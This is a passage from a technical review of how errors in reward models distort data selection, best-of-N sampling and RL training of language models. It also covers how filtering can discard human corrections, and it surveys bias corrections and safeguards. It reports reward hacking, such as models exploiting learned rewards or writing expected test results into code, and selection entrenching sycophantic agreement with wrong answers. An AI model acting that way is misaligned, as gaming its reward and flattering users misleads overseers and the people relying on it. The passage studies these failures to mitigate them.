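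| Share of data kept | Shift in nats | Limit on the change in average quality | Fall with a reversed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | $1.18\sigma$ | $0.80\sigma$ |
| 10% | 2.30 | $2.15\sigma$ | $1.75\sigma$ |
| 1% | 4.61 | $3.03\sigma$ | $2.67\sigma$ |

Most scores are noisy, not reversed. For a score $s$ that equals true quality $q$ plus independent, normally distributed noise $z$, with both averages set to zero, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the expected true quality as

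$$\mathbb{E}[q \mid s] = s \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(q)}{\mathrm{Var}(q) + \mathrm{Var}(z)}$$

If true quality and the score's error both have variance 1, an answer that scores 2 above average has an expected true quality only 1 above average, and the other point is error. Keeping the top half of answers by this score still raises average quality by 0.56, compared with 0.80 for a score with no error.

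The stricter the selection, the more the results depend on the highest scores. When a developer keeps the top half of the data, answers with the top 1% of scores make up only 2% of what is kept. Best-of-$N$ selection generates $N$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score. With $N = 64$, answers from that top 1% make up 47% of those kept, so a flaw that affects only the highest scores can spoil nearly half of the results.

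According to *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026), whether such a flaw exists depends on how often the score makes very large errors. If errors follow a normal distribution, a larger $N$ keeps improving the selected answer. If very large errors are more common, as in a Student-t distribution, the highest scores eventually reflect only error as $N$ grows, and the selected answer is no better than a random one. It can be worse than random if the score is noisiest on bad answers, because bad answers then get the most extreme scores.

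Gui and colleagues found such failures to be rare in real data. Across 65 combinations of task and learned reward model, with 32 answers to each prompt, the failures occurred only in code generation. They also caused one artificially by hiding the question from one reward model and showing it only the answers. Its accuracy on mathematics then peaked at $N = 4$ instead of 64 and had fallen by 6 percentage points at $N = 256$.

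### What happens when the score becomes the reward

In 2022, Gao and colleagues were the first to measure this kind of failure carefully. Human judgements were too expensive, so they treated a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true standard and trained smaller reward models on its preferences. When they optimised a language model against the smaller models, the true score rose at first and later fell, while the smaller models' score kept rising. This pattern is known as overoptimisation.

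With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the true score followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. For best-of-$n$, the gain peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and falls to zero at $d = \alpha/\beta$, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. Independent normal noise can't explain the fall, because under the formula above, expected quality would always rise with the score. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data.

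The results also show why selection and reinforcement learning can't be compared by KL divergence alone. Reinforcement learning moved much further from the starting model for the same improvement, but when the two methods reached the same proxy score, their true scores were similar, and reinforcement learning's true score peaked higher. In practice, selection needs too many samples to reach a large divergence. Best-of-60,000 is only about 10 nats from the starting model, whereas reinforcement learning moves further with every step until training stops. In these experiments, a KL penalty didn't improve the true score at a given divergence and acted like stopping early.

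*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall with DPO and related losses, which have no separate reward model. More preference data delays the fall, but with diminishing returns. Aouad and colleagues trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and the best achievable true reward grew with the square root of the logarithm of that number. In their theory, the safe KL budget grows with the logarithm itself, so doubling the budget could require going from a thousand comparisons to a million.

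### Recent evidence on selection

Many developers now use a reward model to choose training answers from samples generated by the model being trained. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) varied the number of answers sampled per prompt from 5 to 200 and trained with DPO on the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring ones. Results did not improve steadily with more samples, and they got worse for an instruction-tuned Llama model.

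Most of the problem came from using the lowest-scoring answer as the rejected one. With 200 samples, the Llama model's length-adjusted win rate was 43.1% when the highest-scoring answer was paired with the lowest. It was 48.1% when the rejected answer instead scored about two standard deviations below average. Replacing the highest-scoring chosen answer with one that scored two standard deviations above average made almost no difference. Xiao and colleagues suspect the model overfits to pairs that are too easy to tell apart, so these results are weak evidence that the highest scores were wrong. None of the pairs they tested made a model worse than it was before DPO.

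Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, prove that picking the highest-scoring of several responses makes a fault more common if higher-scoring responses have it more often, and that the effect grows with the number of responses. To test this, they fine-tuned models on mathematics problems in which the user gave a correct answer and the model confirmed it. The models then often confirmed wrong answers as well. Next, they used an outside reward model to pick the highest-scoring of several responses to each prompt, and trained the models on those responses. The rate of confirming wrong answers rose in 18 of 20 runs, by 1.5 percentage points on average. It fell by an average of 0.7 points when the models trained on one of their own responses per prompt without selection.

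The effect was small, and in 15 of 20 runs the same procedure reduced another induced fault, a general tendency to give harmful advice. In most of Africa and Mani's other experiments, an answer's score had little relation to whether the answer was misaligned. Training on model-written answers changed behaviour more than the choice of which ones to use did.

### Why repeated selection loses the limit

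The limit of $\log(1/p)$ applies to a single selection from fixed data. If a model trains on the better-scoring half of its answers, writes new ones, and trains on the better half again, the shifts add up. If it learns each selected set exactly, after ten rounds it writes only answers that would have scored in the top 1/1,024 of its original answers, a shift of 6.9 nats. A flaw confined to the top 0.1% of original scores affects 0.2% of the data after one round but nearly everything the model writes after ten.

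The size of a fixed dataset limits repeated selection, since keeping half the answers each round reduces 1,000 to about one after ten rounds. When the model generates new outputs after each update, as in reinforcement learning, selection can continue indefinitely, and the updated model can write answers that the original would almost never have produced. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (2026) describes theoretical work in which repeated selection by one reward concentrates a model on the highest-scoring outputs. It studies switching at random between two rewards instead.

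*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) found that repeatedly fine-tuning a model on its own outputs usually left traits unchanged or weakened them. Traits grew mainly when DPO continued from the previous round's model, and this growth disappeared when each round restarted from the initial model. Another remedy is to collect new human labels and retrain the reward model between rounds. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same total distance $d$ into $k$ rounds adds $\beta d \log k$ to the final true score if their curve for reinforcement learning holds in every round, but they didn't test this prediction.

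A gate on a fixed set of supervisor answers still limits the damage a wrong score can do, because every answer it passes comes from that set. For this reason, Morimura and colleagues argue that filtered DPO depends less on its reward model's accuracy than methods that optimise the score do. But their filter never restores a dropped pair. If it removed a fifth of the remaining pairs before each of eight passes, only 17% would be left, a shift of 1.8 nats from the original set.

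### Which mistakes cost the most?

The cost of a wrong score also depends on what training does with it. Take the human answer from the discussion of reward-model bias, which is truly 1.0 better than the model's average but has an estimated gap of −0.4. For a small training step, the four responses have these effects:

| Response to the wrong score | Effect on the model's average quality |
|---|---|
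| Lower the weight to $\exp(-0.4) = 0.67$ | Keeps 67% of the gain from ordinary imitation |
| Drop the example permanently | Loses the whole gain, on this pass and every later one |
| Switch to another loss | Replaces the gain with whatever the other signal teaches |
| Lower the answer's likelihood with equal strength | Does as much harm as imitation would have done good |

The damage from switching the loss is the hardest to rank because it depends on what supplies the new training signal. With a verifier, the model may learn as much as it would have from the human answer. But if the reward model that gave the wrong score also supplies the new signal, the same bias that removed the human answer then rewards the style that caused the mistake, which can be worse than dropping the example.

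Accepting a bad answer is a milder mistake for a gate than rejecting a good one, because the model then imitates the bad answer just as it would have in ordinary SFT. Wrong rejections are a harm that ordinary SFT doesn't have, which is a reason to set a loose threshold.

Evidence from pretraining also favours loose filters when computing power is plentiful. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) compared models trained on 670 million tokens of web text with models trained on five filtered versions that kept between 2% and 50% of it. Small models did better with filtering, but with enough training, models with 330 million parameters or more did best on the unfiltered text. Adding documents with shuffled words even improved some models. In *FineVision* (2025), a study of data for models that process images and text, removing examples with low prompted quality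 scores generally didn't beat using all the data.

Filters do help in other conditions. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) found that a common type of quality filter reliably improved benchmark results by removing bad text, not by finding text that closely resembled the best. Noise may also do more harm in alignment data than in pretraining data. A few pages of scrambled text teach a large model little that is harmful, whereas a supervisor's answer teaches it how to behave. Mohri and colleagues themselves note that false text indistinguishable from good text could do harm.

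### When the rejected answer is a correction

Suppose a model praises every business plan users show it, and a human supervisor writes answers that point out serious flaws. A reward model trained on the same raters' preferences may also favour praise. If it does, the supervisor's answers will score below the model's, and the gate will drop them.

The limit on selection doesn't protect these corrections, because keeping half of the data can at most double the share of any kind of answer but can reduce a share to zero. If the corrections make up 1% of the dataset, removing all of them shifts the data by only 0.01 nats. The average score over all prompts would barely change, but the model would continue to praise bad plans.

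No published experiment seems to test whether a gate discards human corrections of a model's values. Africa and Mani's result with an outside reward model comes closest, but it concerns a choice among the model's own answers and came mostly from models without earlier preference training. In a related comparison of their other methods, confirmation of wrong answers rose by almost 20 points in base Llama models but hardly changed in the instruction-tuned versions.

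The argument for letting the score overrule people is that people also make mistakes. A reviewer may object to a plan because of a law that has since changed, and a model that always deferred would learn the error. Morimura and colleagues found that poor answers in the dataset harmed DPO more than they harmed reinforcement learning with a reward model. Exempting every human answer from the gate would allow the damage it was meant to prevent.

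Which danger is greater depends on how the score behaves when the person is right. Suppose a supervisor and a model disagree on 100 prompts, and the supervisor is right on 30 of them:

| | Corrections accepted, of 30 | Mistakes accepted, of 70 |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 30 | 70 |
| Score is right 80% of the time in both cases | 24 | 14 |
| Score shares the model's faults and recognises 20% of corrections | 6 | 14 |

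The gate in the middle row is clearly useful. In the last row, the score still correctly indicates the better answer on 62 of the 100 prompts, yet the model learns more mistakes than corrections. This problem can't be detected from overall accuracy when most disagreements are the supervisor's mistakes. When the reward model and the language model share a fault and both disagree with a person, they count as one opinion, like the two judges who had learned the same outdated guideline.

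### Correcting the reward model

Removing a known bias from the reward model can strengthen another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model by reinforcement learning and subtracted a penalty for length from its reward. Average answers shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended, but the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 while its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change. One likely reason is that cautious qualifications take up space, so a model penalized for length leaves them out.

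A test on a fixed set of answers can miss such a shift. Lamparth and colleagues prove this by constructing four starting models for which all such tests give the same results, even though the correction works for some and does harm for others. They surveyed 30 published studies of bias correction and found none that included the evidence needed to show that a bias had been removed without moving elsewhere. This requires optimising against the corrected reward model, then measuring the length, confidence, flattery and correctness of the new answers. They recommend doing this with at least two different starting models.

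They also retested a published length correction. Over a whole dataset, it reduced the average correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But among answers to the same prompt, three of the four newer reward models had a stronger correlation than before, now favouring short answers. The quality gap compares answers to the same prompt, so it would be affected by this new bias.

Shinoda and colleagues found a similar trade-off on RM-Bench, where style sometimes favours the correct answer and sometimes the wrong one. Correcting only for length raised one reward model's accuracy from 50% to 80% when style favoured the wrong answer, but lowered it from 88% to 60% when it favoured the right one. Their own method suppresses fewer than 2% of the reward model's neurons, chosen because their activity tracks features such as length, bold text and exclamation marks. It changed the benchmark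 results little but improved the models trained on the resulting preferences. With labels from a 2-billion-parameter reward model, a Llama model's length-adjusted win rate rose from 37.5% to 41.9%. Labels from a 70-billion-parameter reward model, which had the best benchmark scores, gave 40.6%.

Developers can also retrain the reward model with different example weights. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, estimate how giving more weight to each preference pair would change a reward model's loss on the parts of RM-Bench. They then retrain the model with weights chosen to make it rely less on style. Accuracy rose by 14.2 points where style favours the wrong answer and fell by 14.0 where it favours the right one, with almost no change overall. A more detailed target gave a better balance (+10.2 and −5.6) but reduced accuracy on a separate benchmark by 4.3 points.

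The new weights made the reward model much worse at recognising harmless requests that deserve an answer. Because this method ties every change to a particular pair, Wang and colleagues could trace most of that damage to a small class of training pairs. They confirmed the cause with an experiment that removed those pairs' effect, then used the finding to design the more detailed target.

### Limiting the effect of an error that remains

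Using several reward models helps when they make different mistakes, but if three of them all overrate the model's style by 1.4 points, so does their average. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) cites earlier evidence that using several reduces the exploitation of reward models but doesn't eliminate it. Some methods also lower uncertain scores. That makes sense when choosing among a model's own answers, but a gate that does this might reject more human corrections, because unfamiliar writing tends to make scores uncertain.

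Bounding the weights limits the damage even if nobody knows which scores are wrong. If every weight lies between 0.5 and 2, no example's share of the total weight can grow or shrink by more than a factor of four. The evidence for softer selection, which chooses at random among high-scoring options instead of always taking the highest, is modest. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested it on models that control robots. It reduced the harm from overrated actions, but no single degree of softness was best for both safety and task success.

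Where a verifier exists, it removes the problem of style, because bold text doesn't help a program pass its tests. *Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (2025) notes that developers already filter code and mathematics data with compilers and known answers. The failures that Gui and colleagues found in code generation came from learned reward models, though running the code would often have been possible. A model trained with reinforcement learning may learn to write the expected test results into its code, but this is less of a danger when the verifier only checks answers a supervisor has already written.

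For other tasks, developers need trusted labels for a sample of the score's decisions. Gui and colleagues use such labels to check whether the highest-scoring answers are better than average, and limit $N$ if they aren't. They set the limit using half of the data and test it on the other half. The limit reliably helped where the check had predicted a problem, though the reward model's ordinary ranking accuracy predicted this about as well.

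A gate needs the opposite check, on the supervisor's answers that it rejects. If independent experts examine 300 randomly chosen rejections and find that all were correct, probably fewer than 1% of the gate's rejections are wrong. As with other clean labels, rare subjects need their own samples. The experts must also be different people from the raters whose judgments trained the reward model, or they may approve its mistakes.

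A developer can also let a random share of examples bypass the gate. Suppose 10% do, and the gate keeps half of the others. Even if the gate rejects every correction of some fault that reaches it, a tenth of those corrections survive, and their share of the training data falls to 18% of its original level instead of zero. However, a tenth of the bad answers also survive. No published study appears to have tested this safeguard in alignment training. The closest support comes from research on models trained repeatedly on synthetic text. Keeping enough human data can prevent or lessen the decline in these models' quality, according to *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026).
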